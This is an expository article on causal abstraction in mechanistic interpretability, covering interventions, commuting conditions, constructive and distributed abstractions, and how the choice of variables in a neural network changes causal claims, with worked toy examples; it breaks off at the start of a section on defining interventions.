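# When is a causal claim about a neural network well posed? Variables, diagrams and causal abstraction

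## What a causal abstraction claim says

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what a trained neural network computes between input and output, and to explain it in terms a person can follow. A neural network consists of many simple numerical units, called neurons, and training adjusts the weights on the connections between them. Anyone who has the weights can trace every multiplication, but a list of millions of multiplications explains very little. Researchers therefore offer summaries, such as that the network implements a certain algorithm, or that a small circuit inside it causes a certain behaviour. Causal abstraction is the mathematical theory of when such a summary is right. It grew out of work on causal models in general, with examples including gases, brains and electorates, and interpretability researchers later applied it to neural networks.

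Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the idea with a toy claim. A network takes three whole numbers x, y and z, each from 0 to 9, and outputs their sum. The claim is that it adds x and y first and then adds z. Perfect accuracy would not show this, because a network that added y and z first would give the same outputs, and so would one that had memorised all thousand answers. The claim concerns a location inside the network, L₁, that supposedly holds the partial sum x + y.

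"Sits" has to mean that the rest of the network uses the activity at L₁ as the partial sum, so that putting a different sum there should change the output by the right amount. Being able to read x + y off that activity is not enough, because a network can carry information that its later layers never use. Geiger and colleagues construct a small network in which a probe (a second model, trained to read information out of the first) finds such unused information. Stating the claim exactly requires a causal model of the algorithm, a causal model of the network, and a rule for getting from one to the other.

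### Causal models and interventions

A deterministic causal model consists of variables, each with a range of possible values, and a function for each variable, its mechanism, which computes its value from the values of other variables. For the adding algorithm the model, C₊, is short:

$$S_1 = x + y, \qquad w = z, \qquad S_2 = S_1 + w$$

S₂ is the output. The diagram follows from the equations. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines Y as a parent of X exactly when changing Y, with every other variable held fixed, can change what X's mechanism returns. S₁ therefore has x and y as parents and no arrow from z.

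An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant and leaves all the other mechanisms unchanged. The model then computes as usual. On the input (1, 2, 3), the model C₊ gives S₁ = 3 and outputs 6. If we set S₁ to 9, the inputs x and y are still 1 and 2, but S₁ no longer depends on them, and the output is 9 + 3 = 12. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) include in the model a list of allowed interventions, which are the ones that somebody cares about or can carry out. Several of the arguments below depend on which interventions are in that list.

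A network's forward pass, its single run from input to output, fits the same definition. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, write it as a chain of functions, one for each layer,

$$h_1 = f_0(x), \qquad h_{\ell+1} = f_\ell(h_\ell), \qquad \text{output} = f_L(h_L)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector of activations (the neurons' current values) in layer ℓ. Take each activation as a variable and the arithmetic that produces it as its mechanism, and the forward pass simply solves the model. To intervene, overwrite some activations partway through and let the remaining layers run as usual.

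Neural networks are unusually well suited to causal analysis because researchers can observe and change every activation. Epidemiologists, by contrast, have to worry about unmeasured causes and experiments they aren't allowed to run. The difficulty with networks is choosing how to describe them. Neurons are one possible set of variables, but the definition doesn't imply that they are the best one.

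### Intervene then abstract, or abstract then intervene

A causal question can lack a single answer if its summary variable is badly chosen. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of total blood cholesterol. Researchers once treated it as a cause of heart disease, but some trials of diets that raised it found an increase in the disease and others found a decrease. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, which act on the heart in opposite directions, so two diets that raise the total equally can have opposite effects. The effect of raising total cholesterol therefore depends on which kind rises.

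The remedy is a consistency requirement between the detailed model and the summary. Let L be the low-level model and H the high-level one. An abstraction map τ takes each complete state of L to a state of H. A second map, ω, takes interventions on L to interventions on H, and a third, τ_U, takes inputs to inputs. The requirement, known as the commuting condition, is that

$$\tau\big(L_i(u)\big) = H_{\omega(i)}\big(\tau_U(u)\big)$$

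for every allowed low-level intervention i and every input u, where $L_i(u)$ is the state that L reaches on input u under the intervention i. The left side intervenes in the network, lets it run, and then translates the result. The right side translates first and intervenes in the algorithm. If the two routes always end in the same place, anyone who wants to predict the effect of an intervention can work with the algorithm and forget the network. Total cholesterol fails the condition, since two diets that map to the same high-level intervention lead to different rates of disease.

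For the adder, the natural intervention to try is an interchange intervention: during the run on a base input, give a variable the value that it takes on a source input. Take (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source. In the algorithm, S₁ receives 4 + 5 = 9 and the output becomes 12. In the network, the experimenter records the activations at L₁ during the run on (4, 5, 6), writes them into L₁ during the run on (1, 2, 3), and looks at the output. With a = (x, y, z) as the base and a′ = (x′, y′, z′) as the source, the claim that L₁ plays the part of S₁ requires

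$$N_+^{\,L_1 \leftarrow a'}(a) \;=\; C_+^{\,S_1 \leftarrow a'}(a) \;=\; x' + y' + z$$

for all a and a′. There are a thousand possible inputs and so a million ordered pairs.

One pair is weak evidence, and this one can't show whether L₁ holds x + y or y + z. If L₁ held y + z, the same swap would give 1 + 11 = 12, which is also what the x + y hypothesis predicts. The two predictions match whenever x and z change by the same amount from base to source. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab uses the same toy network with (1, 3, 5) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source. With that pair, the swap gives 9 + 5 = 14 if L₁ holds x + y, and 1 + 11 = 12 if it holds y + z.

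Interchange interventions also help to build the map τ. We don't know in advance which sum a given vector at L₁ stands for, but it is easy to find an input that produces the vector and compute x + y for that input. Geiger and colleagues construct τ this way in their 2025 paper. If two inputs with different sums produce the same vector, no consistent map exists and the claim fails at that location. τ assigns no high-level value to vectors that no input produces.

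### From exact transformation to constructive abstraction

The commuting condition leaves much unspecified, especially how freely one may choose τ and ω. Successive definitions have mostly restricted that choice.

Rubenstein and colleagues began with probabilistic models and defined an *exact transformation* by applying the commuting condition to distributions. The distribution that L produces under i, pushed through τ, must equal the distribution that H produces under ω(i). The map ω can be any that reaches every allowed high-level intervention and preserves order, so that if one low-level intervention extends another, its translation extends the other's translation.

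Beckers and Halpern showed that this definition is too permissive. Take two unrelated models, allow only the empty intervention on each, and put all the probability on a single context in each. Each model is then an exact transformation of the other. Their first repair, the *uniform* transformation, rules this case out by requiring a match for every low-level distribution, but it still allows models that differ on whether X₁ causes X₂ to be transformations of each other. Suppose X₁ causes X₂ in one model, and neither variable affects the other in the second. If the only allowed interventions are setting X₁ in the first model and setting both variables to the same value in the second, each model is a uniform transformation of the other. This happens because ω pairs "set X₁" with "set both".

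So they stopped treating ω as a free choice and derived it from τ. An intervention i narrows the possible states of L to the set R_L(i) of states that agree with it. The derived map is

$$\omega_\tau(i) = j \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \tau\big(R_L(i)\big) = R_H(j)$$

and where no such j exists, i has no translation. One of their examples has 99 voters in three groups of 33, with a high-level model that records only each group's total. Fixing the votes of a whole group translates into fixing that group's total. Fixing one voter's "yes" translates into nothing, because it rules out a total of zero without settling what the total is.

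Given ω_τ, H is a **τ-abstraction** of L when τ reaches every high-level state, some map τ_U from low-level inputs onto high-level inputs satisfies the commuting condition, and the allowed high-level interventions are exactly the translations of the allowed low-level ones. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), by Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, starts from this notion and calls exact transformation "arguably too flexible". The abstraction is *strong* if every conceivable intervention on H has a low-level counterpart. A reasonable abstraction can fail to be strong. For example, suppose one high-level variable counts the black pixels in the upper half of an image and another counts those in the left half. Because the halves overlap, no change to the pixels sets one count while leaving the other free to take any value.

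For networks the important step is the next one. H is a **constructive abstraction** of L if it is a strong τ-abstraction and τ splits into separate pieces,

$$\tau(v) = \big(\tau_1(z_1), \ldots, \tau_n(z_n)\big)$$

where $z_1, \ldots, z_n$ are the states of non-overlapping sets of low-level variables, one set for each high-level variable, and whatever low-level variables remain drop out. In a network this means separate sets of neurons for separate variables. The toy claim has this form, with L₁ for S₁ and L₂ for w.

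Geiger and colleagues give a fuller example in the 2025 paper, using a hand-built network for a task they call hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm computes one truth value for each pair and compares the two. In the network, four neurons of the first hidden layer stand for the first truth value and the other four stand for the second. The alignment leaves out the second hidden layer. They prove that every alignment of this kind amounts to three operations: discard some variables, merge others into clusters, and merge the values of each cluster (here, a range of real-numbered activity becomes True or False).

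Strong abstraction must hold under every high-level intervention, including those that set S₁ and w together. Swapping L₁ and L₂ one at a time does not always establish this, although the informal argument in the 2021 paper treats it as enough. For example, a network could also pass its input straight to the last layer and return L₁ + L₂ if at least one of the two agrees with that input, and 0 otherwise. It would give the right output under every single swap but the wrong output when both are swapped.

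Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, under some minor technical conditions, every strong τ-abstraction is constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong τ-abstractions that are not constructive. Requiring different high-level variables to correspond to separate sets of neurons is therefore an extra assumption, and anyone making a causal abstraction claim has to decide whether to include it.

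### When a variable is spread over several neurons

Many interpretability researchers think that commitment is too strict, since networks often spread one concept over many neurons and use one neuron for several concepts. Geiger and colleagues show how this can happen with just two. Two inputs x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, feed two neurons through a rotation by 20 degrees:

$$y_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ + x_2 \sin 20^\circ, \qquad y_2 = -x_1 \sin 20^\circ + x_2 \cos 20^\circ$$

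The output unit undoes the rotation, adds the two results and returns 1 if the sum is 2, so the network computes "x₁ and x₂". To test the claim that y₁ stands for x₁ and y₂ for x₂, we can run the network on the base input (0, 1) and replace y₁ with its value on the source input (1, 0). The same swap in the algorithm makes x₁ and x₂ both 1, so it should return 1. In the network, both neurons then have the value 0.94, the un-rotated sum is about 1.77, and the output is 0. The claim therefore fails, even though the two neurons together encode x₁ and x₂.

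They reappear after a change of coordinates. An alignment map φ is an invertible re-coding of a layer's activations, in this case the rotation backwards. Swap the first coordinate of the re-coded activations, undo the re-coding, and the neurons take the values 1.28 and 0.60, for which the output is 1, as predicted. H is a **distributed abstraction** of L when

$$\tau(h) = \big(\tau_1(\varphi(h)_1), \ldots, \tau_n(\varphi(h)_n)\big)$$

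where $\varphi(h)_1, \ldots, \varphi(h)_n$ are non-overlapping blocks of the re-coded coordinates. The interventions change along with the variables. To set block k to the value c, compute φ(h), replace block k by c, and apply φ⁻¹ to return to neurons. In effect H is a constructive abstraction of the re-coded network. If φ leaves everything as it is, the definition reduces to constructive abstraction, so the distributed version is the more permissive of the two.

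This fits the older theory awkwardly, because setting one re-coded coordinate changes both neurons to values that depend on the other coordinate, and an intervention that replaces a mechanism with a constant cannot express that. The 2025 paper therefore allows a wider class of operations, "interventionals", which turn old mechanisms into new ones. It singles out families of interventionals that behave like ordinary interventions, in that the order does not matter when they set different variables, and the later one overrides the earlier when they set the same variable. The paper also leaves out probability, since a forward pass involves no chance.

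The choice of which φ to allow determines how permissive the distributed definition is. Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ is unrestricted, then under fairly mild assumptions any network maps perfectly onto any algorithm.

### A definite claim, a true claim, the only true claim

A claim is well posed if it states enough for a test to have one definite outcome, whether or not that outcome supports the claim. For example, the claim "L₁ is the first forty neurons of the hidden layer, and it plays the part of S₁ in C₊ for all inputs from 0 to 9" may well be false of a given network, but it is well posed because a million swaps would determine whether it is true.

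Rubenstein and colleagues call statements such as "LDL causes heart disease" meaningful only if the high-level model is an exact transformation of the one underneath. This is right for statements made within the high-level model, as the example of total cholesterol shows. But the statement that one model abstracts another has a definite meaning whether or not it is true.

"This network adds x and y first" is not well posed on its own, because it might mean that a particular location carries the sum or that some location does. The definitions allow either reading. Beckers and Halpern call H a constructive abstraction of L if a suitable τ *exists*, while the Stanford AI Lab post describes the abstraction as holding "under our chosen alignment". A failed swap at L₁ refutes the claim that L₁ carries the sum, but not the claim that some location does, since the sum might be somewhere else. The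 second claim can also be well posed, but only after someone specifies which locations and maps are eligible.

A true causal abstraction claim is often not the only true one about a system. If C₊ abstracts the adder, so does a coarser model that goes directly from x, y and z to the total, ignoring S₁ and w. These two descriptions are compatible. Rival algorithms are more troubling, and Sutter and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that many algorithms can align with the same network. The theory was not designed to choose among them. Rubenstein and colleagues write that "there is no such thing as a 'correct' model", and they offer no criterion for choosing among the exact transformations of a system.

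### What a claim has to fix

Trained networks rarely satisfy the commuting condition exactly, so in practice a claim also needs a way to score a partial fit. Geiger and colleagues (2025) define one with three adjustable parts: a measure of the distance between the results of the two routes, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that summarizes the results as one number. The best-known case is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* uses the worst case instead of an average. An adder that gives the wrong output on a thousand of its million interchange interventions has an IIA of 99.9 per cent, but its worst-case error may still be large.

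The set of interventions matters just as much. Rubenstein and colleagues point out that their worked examples would stop being exact if they allowed more interventions on the low-level model. In *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026) define abstraction relative to a stated "context", which consists of the interventions and the distributions of outside conditions over which the abstraction has to hold. For a network, those outside conditions are its inputs.

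A claim that a network implements an algorithm therefore has six things to state.

- The network graph settles which pieces of the network count as variables, whether single neurons, whole layers or directions within a layer, and which of them feed which.
- The high-level model gives the algorithm's variables, their ranges and their equations, with the intermediate steps included.
- The map ties each high-level variable to a place in the network and a code for its values, or else names the class of maps that a search may try.
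- The interventions are the settings, at both levels, under which the network and the algorithm have to agree.
- The input range is the set or distribution of inputs the claim covers, since an adder that works on single digits may do something else with larger numbers.
- The measure of success says how to compare the two results, how to combine the comparisons, and what score counts as a pass.

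## Choosing the variables and the diagram for the network

Taking each activation as a variable gives one legitimate graph of the network, but there are others. Re-coding the activations produces new variables whose equations are just as accurate on every input but may lead to a different conclusion about whether one quantity affects another.

### Three diagrams for one sum

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons that copy them, and an output that adds the neurons:

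$$h_1 = x_1, \qquad h_2 = x_2, \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

On the input (0, 0) everything is 0. If we raise h₁ to 1 and leave h₂ at 0, y moves from 0 to 1, so h₁ has an effect of 1 on y.

Now describe the same hidden layer by h₁ and the sum u = h₁ + h₂. This loses no information, because h₂ = u − h₁. The equations become

$$h_1 = x_1, \qquad u = x_1 + x_2, \qquad y = u$$

and h₁ no longer has an arrow to anything. If we raise h₁ to 1 and keep u at 0, y stays at 0. The neuron h₂, which is missing from this diagram, has silently become −1. "Keeping everything else fixed" now means keeping u fixed, and that takes a change in h₂ that exactly cancels the change in h₁.

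We can also draw u as a child of h₁:

$$h_1 = x_1, \qquad u = h_1 + x_2, \qquad y = u$$

Raising h₁ to 1 now raises u to 1, which in turn raises y. The total effect of h₁ on y, which counts every route, is again 1. Its direct effect, the part that remains when all other variables stay fixed, is 0 because h₁ affects y only through u.

| Hidden variables | y on an ordinary input (x₁, x₂) | y on (0, 0) after setting h₁ to 1 | The same, with the other hidden variable kept at 0 |
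|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ and h₂ | x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 1 |
| h₁ and u, no arrow between them | x₁ + x₂ | 0 | 0 |
| h₁ and u, with an arrow from h₁ to u | x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 0 |

We can't tell the three apart by recording ordinary runs, however many inputs we try, because h₁, h₂, u and y take the same values in all of them.

Experiments can't decide between the three models either, once we specify which values the experimenter writes into the two neurons. Writing (1, 0) gives an output of 1, and writing (1, −1) gives 0. All three models predict both results correctly, but they differ in which of the two operations counts as "set h₁ to 1". So the sentence "h₁ affects y" is incomplete until we say which other variables are in the model and how they are connected.

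The freedom is larger than a choice between 1 and 0. Let u_k = k·h₁ + h₂ for any number k. Then

$$y = u_k + (1-k)\,h_1$$

so the effect of h₁ on y, with u_k fixed, is 1 − k. It is 1 for k = 0, 0 for k = 1 and −2 for k = 3. The same neuron raises the output, leaves it alone or lowers it, depending on its companion variable. Partial derivatives have this ambiguity too, which is why thermodynamics textbooks write the quantities that stay constant as subscripts.

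Woodward's *Downward Causation and Levels* uses an interventionist account of causation, on which X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would regularly change Y. On this account, only variables can be causes or effects, and a causal relationship is not clearly specified until its variables are. Saying that "the hidden layer" causes the output does not yet specify a causal relationship, because it does not say which variables are involved.

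### Which coordinates a transformer singles out

Real networks have millions of candidates for h₁ and u, but their architecture limits the choice in some places. Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token of text, the residual stream, and every layer reads this vector and adds something to it. The layer's attention heads carry information between tokens, and its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a block of neurons that processes each token separately. With r for the residual stream, one MLP block computes

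$$r_{\text{new}} = r + W_{\text{out}}\; g(W_{\text{in}}\, r)$$

where $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are matrices of weights and g acts on each neuron separately. A common g is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero.

Let R be any rotation, and store s = Rr instead of r. If we also replace $W_{\text{in}}$ by $W_{\text{in}}R^{-1}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ by $RW_{\text{out}}$, the block computes

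$$s + R\,W_{\text{out}}\; g(W_{\text{in}}R^{-1}s) = R\,r_{\text{new}}$$

which is the old result, rotated. Make the matching change in the attention heads, at the input and at the output, and the whole network gives the same answers as before on every text. The weights have absorbed the rotation. (Transformers also normalise the stream. Dividing by its length is harmless here, but any learned scale for each coordinate has to move into the neighbouring weights first, and a version that subtracts the mean singles out one direction that R must leave alone.)

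Coordinate 5 of the residual stream is now a different quantity, so setting it to zero in both networks will generally give different results. A claim about that coordinate depends on how the network happens to store its vectors, whereas a claim about a direction in the stream does not, because the direction rotates along with everything else. The equivalence covers only what the finished network computes. Adam, a standard training algorithm, adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so training may still give particular coordinates distinctive properties.

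Inside the MLP, by contrast, ReLU does not commute with rotation. It turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair 45 degrees clockwise, we get (0, −1.41), which ReLU turns into (0, 0), and rotating back leaves (0, 0). ReLU commutes only with reordering the neurons or multiplying them by positive numbers. Researchers therefore say that MLP neurons form a *privileged basis*, meaning that the architecture treats those coordinates differently from any others. Attention heads are similar, because each head computes its own pattern of attention over the tokens. We can't mix two heads and compensate by changing the weights, although we can change the coordinates of the vector that a single head passes along.

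This is a good argument for treating neurons as the places where the arithmetic happens one number at a time. It does not show that each neuron represents one thing, and neither neuron did in the two-neuron "x₁ and x₂" network.

Another advantage of rotations is that we need to name only one direction for each variable. In general, a variable in a hidden layer has a direction along which we read it and a direction along which the activations move when we set it. We read h₁ along (1, 0) in all three models, but setting h₁ moves the activations along (1, 0) if h₂ is fixed and along (1, −1) if u is fixed. In a rotated basis the coordinates are perpendicular, so the two directions coincide and we don't need to specify k. But this depends on a convention about scale. If we multiply h₂ by ten and divide the next layer's weights on h₂ by ten, the network computes the same function, but directions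 that were perpendicular may no longer be.

### Neurons, heads, subspaces and learned features

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, survey the units that interpretability researchers use. A mediator is a variable between input and output through which an effect passes. They compare mediators by how fine-grained they are, by whether they form a causal bottleneck, and by whether they belong to the network or come from a model that somebody trains on top of it. To measure the importance of a mediator z, researchers often use its indirect effect,

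$$\text{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \text{do}(z = z_2))$$

where m is some measure of the output, z₁ is the value that z takes naturally on input x, and do(z = z₂) means setting it to z₂. The formula presupposes a choice of variables. In the adder, on the input (1, 0), setting h₁ to 0 gives an indirect effect of 1 if the other variable is h₂, and of 0 if it is u with no arrow from h₁.

This is how Mueller and colleagues weigh the main candidates:

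| Unit | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer or block | So few that even slow methods can cover all of them | Carries many features at once, and changing it has side effects |
| Single neuron | Fine-grained, and researchers can test every one | Often responds to several unrelated things |
| Set of neurons | Can capture what neurons encode jointly | n neurons have 2ⁿ subsets, and a larger set may mix in more unrelated content |
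| Attention head | Far fewer than neurons, and often encodes relations among several tokens | Has several roles, and other heads may compensate for its removal |
| Subspace at an angle to the neurons | Captures concepts spread over many neurons | Finding it takes a specific hypothesis, labelled data or a lot of computing |
| Single direction | Often easier for people to label | Infinitely many candidates, and the search adds parameters of its own |
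| Non-linear feature | Covers cases such as days of the week arranged in a circle | Researchers have studied it far less |

Individual neurons sometimes work well as variables. Bau and colleagues (2020), as described in the survey, found neurons in an image-generating network that produce trees or windows, and confirmed this by switching them off or activating them artificially. But a single neuron may respond to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers, and then no short label fits it. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer of n neurons represents many more than n concepts as overlapping directions, with only a few concepts active on any given input.

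Compensation among heads can change the measured effect of removing one. Suppose one head supplies an answer and a backup head supplies it only if the first one fails. Removing the first head changes nothing, so its total effect is 0. If we also keep the backup inactive, the answer disappears, so the first head's direct effect is 1. The diagram with an arrow from h₁ to u gives the reverse pattern. If we merge the two heads into one variable, removing that variable destroys the answer. All of these results are correct, so "the head does nothing" would be a poor summary.

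Many researchers have turned to sparse autoencoders because of superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to reconstruct the activations of the first as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Each direction is called a "feature", and its coefficient in the sum is the feature's activation. Mueller and colleagues class the method as correlational because the autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations well. As with a probe, only an intervention can show whether the original network uses these features.

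An autoencoder's features are also difficult to use as variables, because there are usually more of them than neurons in the layer, so the same activations can have several codes. Let the features in our two-neuron layer be the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), with amounts a₁, a₂ and a₃. Then y = a₁ + a₂ + 2a₃. The activations (1, 1) could be one unit each of a₁ and a₂, or one unit of a₃, and the output is 2 either way. If we set a₁ to 0, the output drops to 1 under the first code but stays at 2 under the second, where a₁ was already 0. A sparse autoencoder would tend to produce the second code, since it uses fewer features. Whether a₁ contributes to the output on this input therefore depends on the autoencoder, even though the network is the same. The network graph for a claim about such features has to include the autoencoder and the part of the activations that it fails to reconstruct.

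Mueller and colleagues recommend choosing units to suit the study's purpose, for instance by starting with whole layers and moving to finer units later. They also call for more work on non-linear mediators. This is sensible advice about what to study, but it doesn't address whether claims about different units conflict. Such claims are often compatible. For example, "Head 7 carries the subject's number" and "this direction in the output of head 7 carries the subject's number" can both be true, and the second is more specific.

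### May the graph be rewritten?

Re-coding one layer is a special case of a more radical step, replacing the network graph with any other graph that gives the same output on every input and then stating the hypothesis about the replacement. Researchers disagree about whether this is allowed. One exchange about this is on the Alignment Forum, an online forum for AI safety research, in the comments on a post by Erik and co-authors that compares three methods of testing interpretability hypotheses. The post does not address how to turn a network into a graph, which it treats as separate from the methods it compares.

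A commenter objected that the problem does matter. Causal scrubbing, one of the three methods, tests a hypothesis by swapping in activations from inputs that are equivalent under the hypothesis. The commenter said that this method encourages people to write the graph however they like. On this view, the usual topology has no special status, and there is no reason to assume that heads are the right units. People who use the method often split a head's output into subspaces, or write it as a guessed function plus an error term.

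The reply was that completely free rewriting does allow more hypotheses, but that they are no longer precise claims about the original computation. It also expressed some confusion about what a rewriting is, since "there might be no canonical topology for the original computation". The commenter agreed, and said that the graph matters as a source of causal relationships and of smaller pieces that help with search and reasoning, not for its own sake.

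A small example shows what can go wrong. Let the adder receive a further input x₃, which it ignores, and define

$$p = x_1 + x_3, \qquad q = x_2 - x_3, \qquad y = p + q$$

The x₃ terms cancel, so this graph gives the right output on every input. If we set p to the value it takes on another input, where x₁ is the same and x₃ is larger by 5, the output rises by 5. In the rewritten graph, x₃ affects y through p, but in the original network no weight connects x₃ to anything. The effect appears because we added x₃ to one node, subtracted it from another, and then changed only one of the two.

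Writing a head as a guess plus an error looks similar but is safer. We write h₁ as g + (h₁ − g), where g is the guess, and claim that only g matters. To test this, we replace the error with its value on another input and check that the behaviour stays the same. If g is x₁, the error is always 0 and the claim passes. If g is x₃, the swap puts the wrong number into h₁, so the output changes and the claim fails. The test changes only the value of h₁, which the original network allows.

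So a workable condition is that the rewriting should come with a rule for turning every setting of the new variables into a setting of the network's activations at the same place. For the pair (h₁, u), the rule is to write h₁ into the first neuron and u − h₁ into the second. No such rule exists for p and q using only the hidden activations, because h₁ and h₂ don't depend on x₃. Treeification, which copies a shared node so that each path through the network has its own copy, is a borderline case. The two copies can take different values at once, which the original node can't, but an experimenter can produce the same result by changing what each later node receives.

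The commenter also suggested thinking of hypotheses as predictions about behaviour. If they are only that, the graph with p and q is harmless, because it predicts every output correctly. But the claim that a network adds x and y before z is about the intermediate steps of the computation, and the objection to free rewriting is right for claims of that kind.

The two sides largely agreed in the end. The commenter accepted that some applications need restrictions, and mentioned mechanistic anomaly detection, which tries to notice when a network produces its output through an unusual mechanism. In the commenter's example, several sensors watch a diamond. A detector might rely on the network having a single representation of the diamond upstream of all the sensors, possibly spread over many neurons but not duplicated. A rewriting that gives each sensor its own copy removes the single representation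 that the detector relies on.

### Woodward's criteria for choosing variables

Philosophers of science faced this problem long before interpretability researchers did. Woodward (2016) proposed criteria for choosing variables for causal explanation, and *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* (Rice, 2024) lists seven of them. Good variables are well-defined targets for intervention, have unambiguous effects, can be manipulated independently of one another, satisfy the causal Markov condition, allow relationships that are as deterministic as possible, have relationships that remain stable as background conditions change, and yield a graph that accurately represents the causal dependencies.

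Independent manipulation matters most in our example. Woodward states it as *independent fixability*. A set of variables passes if we can set each of them to any of its possible values while setting all the others to any of theirs. Only logical, mathematical and semantic obstacles, and certain restrictions built into the system's space of states, make a setting impossible in this sense. Causal obstacles do not. In an example he takes from the philosopher David Lewis, nobody can say "hello" loudly without saying "hello", so neither is a cause of the other.

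If u is just a name for the sum of the two neurons, the set {h₁, h₂, u} fails, because nobody can set h₁ to 1 and both h₂ and u to 0. An arrow from h₁ or h₂ to u would then represent part of a definition, not a cause. If u is a separate neuron in the next layer, with a weight of 1 from each of the others, the set passes, because an experimenter can overwrite its value whatever the values of h₁ and h₂. The equation u = h₁ + h₂ is the same in both cases. Woodward describes a biological parallel, in which Hodgkin and Huxley used a voltage clamp to fix the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane independently of its ion channels. The channels are parts of the membrane, but the voltage and the channels' behaviour can still be cause and effect, because experimenters can set them separately.

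The pair {h₁, u} passes even if u is only a name for h₁ + h₂, as long as h₂ can take any value, because h₂ can always be set to u − h₁. Independent fixability therefore doesn't distinguish {h₁, h₂} from {h₁, u}, and it detects the definition only when all three variables are present. The result changes if h₁ and h₂ are ReLU outputs, which are never negative. Setting h₁ to 1 and u to 0 would then require h₂ to be −1, so {h₁, u} fails while {h₁, h₂} still passes. This gives the neuron basis some support from outside interpretability. The argument doesn't apply to the residual stream, whose values can be negative.

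The requirement of a well-defined intervention rules out the instruction "raise h₁" on its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* reports that some statisticians and epidemiologists regard a causal claim as unclear when "manipulating" the cause could mean several things with different results. Here it could mean raising h₁ with h₂ fixed or with u fixed. Each of the three diagrams specifies which is meant, so the requirement doesn't help us choose among them.

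Whether a variable is suitable depends on which output we want to explain. The effect of u on y is unambiguous, because y is 1 whether we produce u = 1 by setting (h₁, h₂) to (1, 0), (0, 1) or (5, −4). But if the network has another output, z = h₁ − h₂, the first two settings give z = 1 and z = −1, so u is as bad a variable for explaining z as total cholesterol was in the earlier example. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* points out that the ambiguity about cholesterol would remain in a study with no confounding and no random error, so better data would not remove it. The ambiguity about u likewise remains even though we have all the data about the network.

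Under the causal Markov condition, once we know a variable's parents, the variable gives no further information about variables it doesn't affect. If x₁ and x₂ vary independently and we leave them out of the diagram, h₁ and h₂ are uncorrelated, as they should be with no arrow between them. But h₁ and u are correlated, because u contains h₁, so a diagram with no arrow between them violates the condition. Adding x₁ as a common parent fixes this. Which variables look better also depends on how the inputs vary. If x₁ and the sum x₁ + x₂ are independent, h₁ and h₂ are correlated, and {h₁, u} looks better.

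Determinism doesn't help us choose among the three models, since every equation in them is exact. Stability doesn't help either when y is a plain sum, because each effect is then the same size at every background value. But stability favours u if the output has a ReLU, so that y = max(0, h₁ + h₂). Raising h₁ from 0 to 1 then changes y if h₂ is 0 but not if h₂ is −5, whereas the relationship between u and y is the same however u is divided between the two neurons. We can't apply the criterion of accurately representing the causal dependencies until we know which variables are right, because each diagram meets it for its own variables.

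In the original example u always equals y, so the variable with the cleanest effect on the output is a copy of the output and explains nothing about how the network produced it. This fits Franklin-Hall's objection in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist’s ‘Variables Problem’* (2016) that interventionism, as Woodward presented it in 2003, puts no effective constraints on variables, and so either fails to favour high-level explanations over low-level ones or favours them too much. Woodward's 2016 criteria add constraints, but they still don't exclude u in this example. Causal abstraction instead requires anyone making a causal claim to specify an algorithm with intermediate steps and to locate each step in the network.

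Rice instead objects that the criteria apply only where the aim is causal explanation. Whatever their aim, scientists have to build models from the measurements, data and mathematical techniques they have, a constraint he calls the "tyranny of availability". He concludes that we can usually call a set of variables the best available, but not the most natural. This applies to interpretability, where researchers study neurons and heads partly because they can list them all, and directions partly because an optimiser can search for them. Success with such units is weak evidence that the network has no better ones.

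According to *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022), Woodward first defined causation relative to a set of variables and later removed that relativity from his most general notion of a cause. The paper defends the relative version, and the adder supports it. The simplest way to remove the relativity is to call something a cause of y if it affects y in at least one choice of variables. Then h₁ is a cause, but so is the difference d = h₁ − h₂. With u fixed, d has no effect on y, but with h₂ fixed, y = d + 2h₂ and the effect of d is 1. A suitable choice of variables can give any direction in the layer an effect on y, so every direction counts as a cause. The claim that h₁ affects y when h₂ stays fixed is narrower, and an experiment could show it to be false.

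## Saying which change to the network counts as an intervention

After choosing the variables, we still have to say what it means to set one of them. "Set h₁ to 1" had two readings, depending on whether h₂ or u stayed fixed. A high-level variable that summarises several neurons adds another difficulty. Many combinations of activations give it the same value, so "set S to 3" doesn't specify which combination to write into the network.

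### Two ways to set a sum to 3

Let a network copy its two inputs into two hidden neurons and then weight them unequally:

$$h_1 = x_1, \qquad h_2 = x_2, \qquad y = 2h_1 + h_2$$

Suppose someone claims that the output depends on the hidden layer only through the sum S = h₁ + h₂. Writing (3, 0) or (0, 3) into the two neurons gives S = 3, but y is 6 in the first case and 3 in the second. In general, writing (a, 3 − a) gives y = 3 + a, so if the activations are unrestricted, y can take any value while S stays at 3.

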